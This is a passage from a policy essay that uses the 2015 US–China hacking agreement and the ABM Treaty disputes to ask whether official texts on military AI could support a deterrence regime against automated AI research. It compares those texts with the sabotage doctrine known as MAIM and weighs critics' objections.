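The two governments also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review those answers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

### Why the hacking fell

FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it counted 262 cases in which one of these groups broke into a victim's network, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. Fortune reported that breaches fell by 90% in the last two years of that period. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* puts the level after the agreement at about ten a month and falling.

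The agreement cannot explain most of this, because the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Intrusions dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspects that someone in China wanted to avoid embarrassing news during the summit. Its report gives three other reasons for the longer decline.

One is exposure, as in 2013, when Mandiant, a company that FireEye later bought, publicly blamed a unit of the Chinese army for years of theft from companies. Another is American punishment. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of that unit, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks in April 2015, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing them against Chinese individuals and companies. A week before Xi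 arrived, Obama said he was preparing measures to show China that the hacking would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship" if it was not resolved.

The third reason is that Xi was reorganising the army. He wanted central control of its hackers and was prosecuting officers who used state resources for their own ends, presumably including some who stole secrets at the request of businesses. This explanation fits the dates only partly. Xi's crackdown on such officers began in 2012, well before the decline, and he put the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force on the last day of 2015, after most of the decline had happened.

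The indictments fit the timing best, since the decline began within weeks of them. But Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought that exposure, indictments and the threat of sanctions had all contributed, and a single decline in one country is not enough evidence to separate their effects. FireEye also found no sign of a coordinated change. One group switched from American targets to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. Another kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools, so if Beijing gave a general order, not every group obeyed it.

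The count may also exaggerate the fall, because FireEye sees mainly its own customers' networks and hackers who become more careful drop out of the figures. After a 2014 report exposed one group's favourite tool, the group replaced it with others, some of which were harder to detect.

### Whether China kept the promise

Investigators could count break-ins because they happened on the victims' own computers, but establishing their purpose was much harder. Between August 2015 and March 2016, hackers inside an American technology company's network gathered files on navigation software and apparently prepared to send them out. Such software could guide a missile or go into a commercial product. FireEye concedes that it cannot definitively classify cases like this without knowing how the thief uses the data, which an investigator with access only to the victim's network almost never learns.

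Many companies also sell to both civilian and military customers. An analyst interviewed by The Cipher Brief pointed out that South Korean and Japanese conglomerates belong to their countries' defence industries, so hackers who steal from them may be after commercial or military secrets. At least two American firms hacked in 2016 had government contracts, which made it plausible that the intruders were looking for military information. If China admitted to such thefts, it could explain many of them as attempts to get military information.

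The word "knowingly" gave it a further defence. The 72 groups probably included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers, and their links to the government varied. A ministry that bought stolen designs from a contractor without asking where they came from could claim it had not knowingly supported theft.

In June 2016 a senior American official would say only that the government was still assessing China's compliance. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still hacking American companies to obtain their secrets. That December the Justice Department charged two men over a hacking campaign against dozens of companies, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said that China had broken its promise, which China denied.

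The men charged in 2014 were army officers, whereas those charged in 2018 allegedly worked with a civilian ministry, so Xi's reorganisation may have moved some of the theft from the army to the ministry. By 2018 the United States was also imposing tariffs on China over a long list of complaints, and Chinese leaders could no longer expect to avoid them by limiting hacking. America's earlier threat, which was clear and specific, seems to have reduced the theft for a few years. The wording of the promise probably had less effect, since officials had several ways to evade it.

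### What the ABM Treaty allowed and banned

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Anti-ballistic missile systems shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. If one superpower could protect its whole territory, the other could no longer be sure it could retaliate after an attack and would build more missiles to get through. Both governments therefore agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against missiles.

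The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* and its agreed statements allowed some missile defence. The table summarises their main rules.

| Activity | Status in 1972 |
|---|---|
| Defending the whole country | Forbidden |
| Defending the capital | Allowed within 150 km, with 100 launchers, 100 interceptors and six radar complexes |
| Defending one field of long-range missiles | Allowed within 150 km, with 100 launchers, 100 interceptors, two large radars and 18 smaller ones |
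| Testing at agreed ranges | Allowed, with up to 15 launchers |
| Modernising permitted systems | Allowed |
| New early-warning radars | Allowed only on the country's edge, facing outward |
| Large radars for tracking objects in space | Allowed, with no rule on location |
| Systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles | Forbidden to develop, test or deploy |
| Giving other missiles or radars the ability to stop strategic missiles | Forbidden |
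| Research | Not mentioned |

A 1974 protocol reduced the permitted sites from two per country to one. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States briefly operated a site in North Dakota.

Each side checked on the other without visiting inspectors, using "national technical means", mostly satellites. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it. This could work because the negotiators had based most of the limits on things that can be observed from a distance, such as the number of launchers at a site or the direction a radar faces.

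Where purpose mattered, the negotiators looked for a measurable substitute. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) define a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. With some exceptions, neither side could deploy a modern electronically steered radar with a potential above three million. A 20,000-watt radar with a 100-square-metre antenna has a potential of two million and is permitted. Doubling the antenna area raises the potential to four million, which is permitted only under one of the exceptions.

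Anti-aircraft missiles posed a similar problem because engineers might secretly upgrade them to hit nuclear warheads. The treaty banned testing them "in an ABM mode". The American delegation said this phrase covered, for example, firing a missile at a target that flew like a strategic missile, or firing one at altitudes where no aircraft fly. An observer could then judge the test without knowing what the engineers intended. But the Soviet delegation had not agreed to this American interpretation.

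The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where either could raise a suspicious activity in private. In its early years, whenever the United States raised a Soviet activity, the Soviets either stopped it or supplied information that settled American concerns.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

One dispute the commission could not settle was over a large radar that the Soviet Union began building around 1979 near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The site was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. Early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The Soviets said this one was for tracking objects in space, and radars for that purpose were allowed anywhere.

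Soviet officials knew that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although they publicly said it was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Katayev (1986) also recorded that the Americans disputed the space-tracking explanation.

American officials pressed the complaint for about six years. In August 1988 they announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. They also said they might declare it a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviets had some reason to doubt the warning about new agreements, since the United States had signed a treaty on medium-range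 missiles the year before.

In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he argued dismantling it would open the way to an agreement on strategic arms and entitle Moscow to a clear answer about American radars in Greenland and England. He implied that the army had misled Soviet leaders about the station. Workers were dismantling the radar by May 1990.

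Satellites made the radar impossible to hide, and neither side disputed its position or direction. The Soviets could argue only about its purpose, and the rule on early-warning radars was specific enough to make that argument weak. Even so, the Soviet Union backed down only under a reforming government that wanted better relations. An earlier leadership might have left the radar standing indefinitely.

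### The dispute over new kinds of missile defence

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, including lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying "ABM systems or components" based in space. The treaty allowed research, but SDI would eventually have to test its inventions.

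On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on "new physical concepts" and ruled out only their deployment. In his memorandum for a White House meeting five days later, *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group* (McFarlane, 1985), he told Reagan that this interpretation had come to light while officials were examining the treaty for the boundaries of SDI research.

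This broad interpretation relies on Article II, which describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A laser is none of these, so on this view Article V does not apply to lasers, and they fall under Agreed Statement D instead. That statement says the two sides will discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if such systems are created. If Article V already covered every technology, the negotiators would hardly have needed Statement D.

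Defenders of the narrow interpretation replied that "currently" introduces a list of examples. On that reading, Article V bans any missile defence in space, however it works, and Statement D is still needed to cover lasers at fixed sites on land, which Article V does not mention. The narrow interpretation fits the treaty's purpose better, since a space-based defence of an entire country is what both sides had renounced, but the text leaves some room for the other interpretation.

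The negotiating record did not settle the question. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, he called the legal question ambiguous. In 1972 the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, and the Soviets had resisted before reluctantly agreeing to Statement D. By the 1980s the positions had reversed. The United States, which was ahead in the technology, wanted freedom to test, and the Soviet Union strongly defended the restrictions.

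Nitze also warned, on tactical grounds, that if the United States insisted on the literal wording of single sentences, the Soviets could do the same and keep their radar at Krasnoyarsk. The agreed statement on radars contained an unqualified exception for large radars used to track objects in space, and the American case against Krasnoyarsk relied on reading that exception in light of the whole treaty.

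On 11 October, Reagan ordered SDI to stay within the narrow interpretation, although he called the broad one "fully justified" in the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). His order made the programme somewhat slower, more expensive and less technically certain. The administration could therefore threaten to test more freely later. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which favoured the broad interpretation, argued that it would make investigating new defences faster and cheaper.

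Congress did more than the Soviet Union to hold Reagan to this decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Threaten to Curb ‘Star Wars’* (1985), members were threatening to restrict the $2.75 billion planned for SDI within a week of McFarlane's broadcast. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, said the new interpretation made the treaty "a dead letter".

In a three-part study published in 1987, Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, concluded that the administration's legal case was wrong about the Senate's ratification debate, both countries' later conduct and the secret negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* reports that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department lawyer behind the broad interpretation, conceded that his review of the ratification debate had been "incomplete". He still maintained that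 the Soviets had never accepted a ban on testing. Senator Pete Wilson went further, claiming that American negotiators had failed to get the ban and then told the Senate that they had it.

Nunn also threatened to slow ratification of Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles. On 17 September 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to set aside an amendment that would have removed restrictions on testing space-based defences, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 248* (1987).

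The narrow interpretation restrained tests in practice. At a White House meeting early in 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that an experiment called Delta 181, originally designed as an interception, had been "redesigned to miss". The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record the remark.

Even the broad interpretation might not have permitted the interception. A memorandum in the State Department's historical series sets out the steps needed to justify it. The interceptor had to count as an ABM missile, because the treaty forbade giving other missiles the ability to stop strategic ones. But an ABM missile could not be tested from space unless it also counted as a new technology. The Pentagon argued that this one did, because it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light, whereas older interceptors used radar. If a new sensor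 made a missile a new kind of system, the ban on testing interceptors in space would have covered little.

### The attempt to replace words with numbers

Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had negotiated the treaty together, thought the lawyers were arguing about the wrong thing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* reports that they agreed the real question was what counted as a "component". A laser that can burn through a missile from orbit is clearly a weapon, while a small one on a laboratory bench is not. Nitze had discussed with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov how to divide the range between these extremes by setting a threshold for each technology, much as the radar rule did.

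In 1987, the State Department proposed to Reagan a threshold for testing lasers and interceptors. It would be based on power and the size of the optics for lasers, and on speed for interceptors. Each country could test devices below the threshold without limits, while agreed restrictions would apply to those above it. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have known in advance which experiments the other would tolerate.

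Weinberger did not want to haggle with the Soviets over "how many watts" a laser could have. He feared that any discussion of permitted tests would lead to more restrictions. Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, called the plan unverifiable. This was a serious objection, because a radar's antenna is visible from a satellite, but the power of a laser inside a building would be much harder to measure. In *National Security Decision Directive 261*, Reagan later told his negotiators to refuse any constraints on research, development and testing beyond those in the treaty.

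The dispute ended in July 1993, when the Clinton administration reversed the American position. It declared the narrow interpretation correct "without regard to the technology utilized", as Malamud (1993) reported in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*. George W. Bush later wanted defences that no interpretation allowed. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

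### How far military AI differs

The ABM Treaty mostly concerned large objects that took years to build and had few other uses, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was 30 storeys high. An army can install AI that assesses missile warnings on computers it already owns, and satellites would not detect it. Data centres are as visible as radars, but nobody can tell from the outside what software they run.

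The 2015 promise resembles military AI more closely, since it also dealt with software and allowed or forbade it according to its purpose. But hackers leave traces in their victims' networks that a company like FireEye can count. A Chinese program that picks targets for Chinese missiles leaves no such traces on American computers until someone uses it.

In 1972 the two governments could safely leave research unrestricted, because a laboratory result could not defend a country until engineers had tested and deployed a weapon, and both steps were visible. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, fear that AI research itself could give a state a decisive lead long before its army deployed anything. Congress could also restrain SDI by withholding public money, whereas private companies pay for most advanced AI research.

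The older disputes also left plenty of time for argument. The United States could complain about a half-finished radar for six years because the radar was harmless until it worked, whereas an intelligence recursion might take only months. The penalties were also easier to reverse. If the United States had punished a Chinese company in 2015 for a theft that turned out to be military espionage, it could have lifted the sanctions and apologised. A state could not undo the bombing of a data centre that turned out to have been running weather forecasts.

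## Whether the documents sort military AI in a way a deterrence regime could use

No government has published a list of which foreign AI projects it would tolerate and which it would try to wreck. A planner in Washington or Beijing who wanted one would have to rely on the texts on military AI that governments have issued since 2023, whose drafters mostly wanted to prevent accidents and unlawful attacks.

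| Text | Uses ruled out | Uses accepted on conditions | Automated AI research | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | None | All military AI | Not mentioned | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | None | All military AI | Not mentioned | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Helping to spread weapons of mass destruction; nuclear decisions without human control | All other military AI | Not mentioned; regulation should not hamper research in general | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
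| Lima statement (2024) | Machines deciding to use nuclear weapons | All other military AI | Not mentioned | Accepted | Accepted |
| UN resolution on nuclear command (2025) | Nuclear command systems without human control | AI in nuclear command under human control | Not mentioned | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | None | All military AI | Not mentioned; superintelligence appears as a testing problem | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
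| Washington arrangements (September 2026) | None | None; the two sides will talk and report incidents | Not mentioned | Accepted | Accepted |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | AI acting alone in major military actions | Other military AI, by implication | Not mentioned | Described on television | Not confirmed |

The United States and China have both accepted the Call to Action, the Lima statement and the Washington arrangements. These contain one named limit, on machines deciding to use nuclear weapons, and no way to check whether anyone observes it.

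### Six activities

The texts' usefulness depends on whether they lead to the same decisions as MAIM. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage a bid for "strategic monopoly", an advantage so great that it upsets the nuclear balance and leaves other states at the winner's mercy. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its enemies in most conflicts but still leaves it open to nuclear retaliation.

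| Activity | Official texts | MAIM's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics tool | Accepted on general conditions | Tolerate |
| Target-recommendation system | Accepted if people exercise judgement | Tolerate, unless it can find a rival's nuclear forces |
| Autonomous drone swarm | Accepted on conditions; perhaps ruled out for major actions | Probably tolerate |
| AI analysis of early-warning data | Accepted; human control required under the Seoul wording | Tolerate |
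| Machine authority to launch nuclear weapons | Ruled out | No grounds for sabotage |
| Secret military project to automate AI research | Not mentioned | Sabotage |

A program that predicts when tanks will need spare parts is the easy case. Governments that follow the Political Declaration would test it and train its users, and rivals would not fear it.

A system that recommends targets is harder to classify. Pathways to Action says it should support a person's judgement without replacing it. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and advise states to bring AI into command and control, though they worry that officers will click "accept, accept, accept". They would insist on human approval mainly for severe or escalatory attacks, which is close to the rule Bessent described after Shenzhen. But their list of possible "superweapons" includes software that could locate every mobile nuclear launcher.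 The same image-recognition system might find both supply trucks and missile launchers. The official texts would set the same conditions for both uses, but under MAIM, finding the launchers might provoke an attack.

The drone swarm is acceptable under the Political Declaration once an army has tested it and lawyers and senior officials have reviewed it. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding might rule it out for an invasion, but probably not for a border patrol. Hendrycks and colleagues consider mass production of drones nearly inevitable and recommend hotlines and regular exchanges to prevent clashes. They also count "next-generation drones" among the weapons that could bring subnuclear dominance, but it is unclear whether such dominance would justify sabotage.

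AI that analyses a country's own missile warnings could cause a catastrophic mistake, but it does not give that country a monopoly on anything. Because of the risk of a mistake, the Seoul signatories wanted a person to control every critical action that informs a nuclear decision. The Lima wording permits this use of AI even without that human control.

Giving a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons is the only one of the six that the United States and China have both clearly ruled out. A machine with that authority would be extremely dangerous, but it would not help its owner dominate anyone, so it does not meet MAIM's condition for sabotage. Sabotage would also be a terrible remedy, because an attack on the computers that control a nuclear launch could look like the start of a nuclear war, and the launch software itself might classify it as one.

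The research project is the case MAIM is designed for. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would finish a decade of AI development in a year.

No government mentions such a project, but the Political Declaration would apply to it if an army ran it. The measures cover the development of all military AI, a category that Steene and Jenks interpret very broadly. Senior officials would presumably have to oversee the project as a "high-consequence" application. Under measure I, the army would have to ensure that a system that keeps updating itself keeps its safety features. Under measure H, the system would need an explicit, well-defined use, which is hard to write for a fleet whose task is to invent something new. A conscientious army might find these requirements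 demanding, but it could run the project in secret and still comply. If a private company ran the fleet for its own purposes, the measures would not apply.

### How much the mismatch matters

The texts and MAIM treat most ordinary military AI similarly but differ sharply on machine launch authority and automated research. These differences seem tolerable at first, because a list of permitted uses does not have to name every forbidden project, and the texts accept logistics tools, targeting software and swarms.

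However, the conditions in the texts are so general that the research project could meet them too. If a government announced that everything in a military data centre complied with the Political Declaration, a rival would learn almost nothing about whether the building held supply software or an intelligence recursion, because either could comply. The announcement would be useful only if it were harder to make truthfully about a dangerous project than about a harmless one.

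The American government seems to want to keep limits on military AI separate from the race to develop AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the day after the Shenzhen meeting the Treasury secretary called the AI race and the limit on military AI "two very different" components of the issue. On the same day Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent was therefore offering to restrain what armies do with AI while the United States developed it as fast as possible. Chinese officials who believed Trump's statement would have the fear that leads to sabotage under MAIM, and Bessent's promise about military operations would not ease it.

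### Silence and the *Lotus* principle

A government running the research project might argue that whatever the texts leave out is allowed. International lawyers would recognise the argument from the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France said that Turkey could try him only if a rule of international law gave it the right to, and Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule prohibited it.

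The Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote. It held that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." States later changed the rule on collisions at sea by treaty, but the principle that a state may do what no rule forbids remained influential. The United States relied on the same idea in its 2025 submission to the UN when it warned against presuming limits on military AI just because the technology is new.

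Lawyers dispute how far the principle goes. When the International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 on Kosovo's declaration of independence, Judge Bruno Simma objected to treating the absence of a prohibition as permission. He thought the law could be neutral about an act, or merely tolerate it.

The dispute matters less than it seems for the texts on military AI, because the *Lotus* principle concerns legal rules and none of these texts creates any. The Lima statement did not change the legal status of either machine launch authority, which it addressed, or automated research, which it did not mention. Whether the research project is lawful depends on treaties and customary law, which seem to contain no rule against it.

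The principle also covers only what a state may do, whereas a deterrence regime has to establish what rivals will tolerate. Here the law and MAIM conflict. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A government that automates AI research in its own data centre has not attacked anybody, but one that fires a missile at the building has used force. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so a threat to sabotage it is self-defence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Most international lawyers would probably side with RAND, at least while the danger is only forecast.

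If a document's silence about an activity means anything politically, the meaning comes from how states behave. After the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, people assumed that the US and China would still tolerate military espionage, because both had always practised it and neither had promised to stop. AI research is similarly tolerated today. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, observe that governments see training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand the stakes. If they are right, governments could stop tolerating a project without any change to the official texts.

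### The case for building on the texts

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, gave the best reason to start from simple limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both answers stood out, though neither was especially convenient, and each person could expect the other to notice them too.

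Schelling thought that enemies at war limit their fighting in much the same way. In the Korean War, American commanders kept their bombing south of the Yalu River, the border with China, and did not use nuclear weapons. In the Second World War, the armies in Europe refrained from using poison gas against each other. Enemies can easily arrive at a rule of "no gas" without talking, but a rule of "some gas" would have required them to agree on how much, against whom and where. On this account, a good limit has to be conspicuous, so that both sides settle on the same line and know when someone has crossed it, even if a different limit would prevent more harm.

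"No machine decides to use nuclear weapons" has this quality, whereas "AI may analyse warning data if officers have adequate control" resembles "some gas". This difference may be why the Lima sentence survived a change of president while more detailed texts lost signatures. Perry World House also sees more room for agreement on AI's role in nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear issues.

A first limit can also make later ones easier. Observers doubted that the first official American–Chinese talks on AI, in May 2024, had touched on nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Six months later, the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should make those decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites their statement as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding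 accidental war and might also cooperate on early warning. Since then, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and to report incidents, but they have not jointly published a second limit.

The existing limit may expand through interpretation. Horowitz (2026), one of the Pentagon officials who worked on the Political Declaration, writes that four nuclear powers (China, France, Britain and the United States) have publicly said they will keep AI out of "key decision-making involving nuclear weapons". That is broader than the Lima sentence, which does not rule out AI in the decision as long as people control it. If officials in both the United States and China adopted his interpretation, the limit would expand without new negotiations, but if only Americans did, they might accuse China of breaking a promise it never made.

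Declared uses could also serve as a baseline for detecting changes. Suppose China states that software sorts its missile warnings but an officer assesses each one, and American intelligence later learns that officers no longer do so. The statement would give the Americans a reason to ask about a change they might otherwise have taken for routine reform, and an evasive answer would itself be a warning. CNAS adds that exchanging views on military AI can help the two armed forces tell accidents from intended uses, and that diplomacy can support deterrence by telling a rival how the United States would respond to specific behaviour.

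### The case against, and the replies

Critics can accept all of this and still object that governments have limited how states use AI, while the danger in MAIM comes from what states develop. The Political Declaration does cover development, as the research project showed, but only how carefully an army should build its systems. It does not address whether an army should build a particular system at all.

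At the end of the Declaration, the endorsing states promised to "refine these measures or establish additional measures", so they could add a measure on automated research without starting again. This would be a natural next step for allies. But the endorsers' meetings have stopped, and China would not be present even if they resumed.

Schelling's argument is also less helpful for research than for nuclear launch. "No fully automated AI research" sounds as clear as "no gas", but it is harder to check. Soldiers notice gas, whereas a rival cannot easily see how many human researchers still work in a laboratory, and a government could keep a few there to approve whatever the AI systems produce. The limit on nuclear launch is therefore more conspicuous, but the limit on research seems more important. A defender might answer that states should agree on the nuclear limit first and use the resulting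 contacts to discuss research. That is reasonable advice for diplomats, but it gives no protection against automated research in the meantime.

The same model can also serve both permitted and forbidden ends. A language model that writes supply requests for an army can write code for AI experiments. Many laws regulate how a tool is used, and a ban on stabbing is useful even though kitchen knives are legal. But police can investigate a stabbing after it happens, while a state that discovers a completed intelligence recursion may have no opportunity to respond.

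The lack of verification matters more for some limits than for others. If one side secretly broke the Lima promise, the other would be in more danger, but it would keep its own nuclear weapons and could still deter a deliberate attack. A broken promise about automated research might leave the other side with no deterrent. A government can therefore reasonably accept an unverified limit on launch authority, but it would be reckless to accept one on research. This is a reason to value the Lima statement for what it covers, but also to doubt that negotiators could extend it to research by changing a few words.

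The hardest objection to answer is that the United States and China have accepted so little in common. Nearly all the useful detail, such as the Blueprint's list of high-impact applications and the references to fatigue in Pathways to Action, is in texts that one or both have rejected. Perry World House offers a partial reply. Companies develop so much of this technology that its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and negotiators could refer to them more easily than to classified military programmes. The two governments might therefore use a common test even without agreeing on a political text.

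### Confidence-building and arms control

After the September 2026 summit, the political scientist Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks against judging the new American–Chinese arrangements as arms control. She treats the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures because they lack the restraints, verification and enforcement that arms control usually involves.

Lonergan does not expect arms control for AI soon. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired, and no great power seems eager for another. AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and gives states reasons to conceal what they have. Governments also rarely give up a military advantage before they know its size, and nobody knows how much advantage AI will bring.

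Confidence-building measures can succeed with less than a deterrence regime needs. A 1972 agreement helped American and Soviet warships avoid crises at sea, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used a crisis line to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Lonergan thinks such measures are unlikely to deter aggression but can create shared expectations, so a state that departs from those expectations gives its rival early warning. She also sees a risk that negotiating the measures becomes an end in itself and displaces their practical benefits.

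Her argument lowers the standard the texts have to meet. The incident channel could prevent an accidental war even if the two governments never discussed an intelligence recursion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That memorandum would serve the same purpose.

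It also limits how useful the texts can be for MAIM. A confidence-building measure can carry a warning, as Obama's message did, but a state cannot learn from it which projects its rival will tolerate. Lonergan may not regret this limit, since her *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites the ideas of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example of the hype about military AI. If she is right that they exaggerate, governments need good communication more than a list of targets.

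### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

Some critics of MAIM argue that it could not work even with a better list. Wildeford and Delaney compare it with nuclear deterrence, where the established nuclear powers accept one another's possession of the weapons and treat a launch as the red line. They argue that AI development has no equivalent of a launch, because a state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They call this problem "salami slicing".

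A comment under Hendrycks and Khoja's article, written as if from the *Superintelligence Strategy* team, replies that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a clear red line, and that governments could refine it through official and unofficial talks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can show that a state has crossed a line.

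The reply works for a flagrant case but not for gradual steps. If AI does 70% of a laboratory's research this year and 90% next year, the project stays exempt until very late because of the word "fully". Using small acts of sabotage as messages is also risky. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves point out that AI training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, so the owner of a failed training run might not realise that anyone had sent a message.

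Definitions are difficult even for specialists. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, one participant pointed out that "autonomous self-improvement" could include a tool that makes code run faster. Another, formerly at a leading AI laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude line would cover some harmless research, but governments could agree on whether someone had crossed it.

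The critic David Abecassis expects a recursion to last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take longer, and answer that states could in any case choose an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. But an earlier line would be closer to ordinary AI development, so rivals would be more likely to mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, and states would have more need of a list of permitted activities.

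The most detailed criticism is that rivals may misread each other's progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. The opposite mistake is to miss a real breakthrough. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies had on comparable systems, and senior American officials said that it surprised them. Counting chips and data centres would not have revealed the better algorithms behind it.

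Arnold also warns that progress may come in bursts, that each government would have to watch many laboratories, and that spying to judge a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology. He doubts that either government would tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones accurately and in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict but say it would do so in any race for superintelligence. They expect MAIM to help, because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. The first point is true, but governments that have publicly accepted sabotage as a normal response may act on bad intelligence more readily than others. Whether MAIM helps therefore depends largely on whether inspections begin before the first serious mistake.

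Rehman and colleagues raise a different problem. A state threatened with an attack on its AI programme may as well continue, because it would also lose the programme by giving it up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals should tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to steer the state towards safer ones. This works only if the state believes rivals will leave the safer methods alone. A credible list of permitted activities would give it reason to believe that, but none of the official texts provides one.

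*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes distinguishing destabilizing AI projects from "acceptable use". It suggests inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, so that nobody attacks data centres that merely run consumer services. The passage does not mention the Political Declaration or the REAIM texts.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, so even a perfect list would not be enough without that belief. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he accepts one part of the theory, that the leader in AI may gain an enormous advantage, but nothing he has said suggests that he accepts the other part, that China may stop him.

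Two of the RAND critiques favour reducing the need to sort military AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) also relies on resilience. A state that expects to survive its rival's lead can wait for better information about a suspicious data centre, and misclassifying it would do less damage. Resilience might not help much against a true superintelligence, but nobody can be sure in advance that a rival's project will produce one.

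### What a usable list would have to add

To serve a deterrence regime, a list would have to describe the research project that worries people most. "Fully autonomous AI research" is a start, but inspectors would need something to measure, such as how much computing power automated experiments may use before a named person must approve more. Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, like the 1972 limit on radar power, and governments would have to revise it as technology improved.

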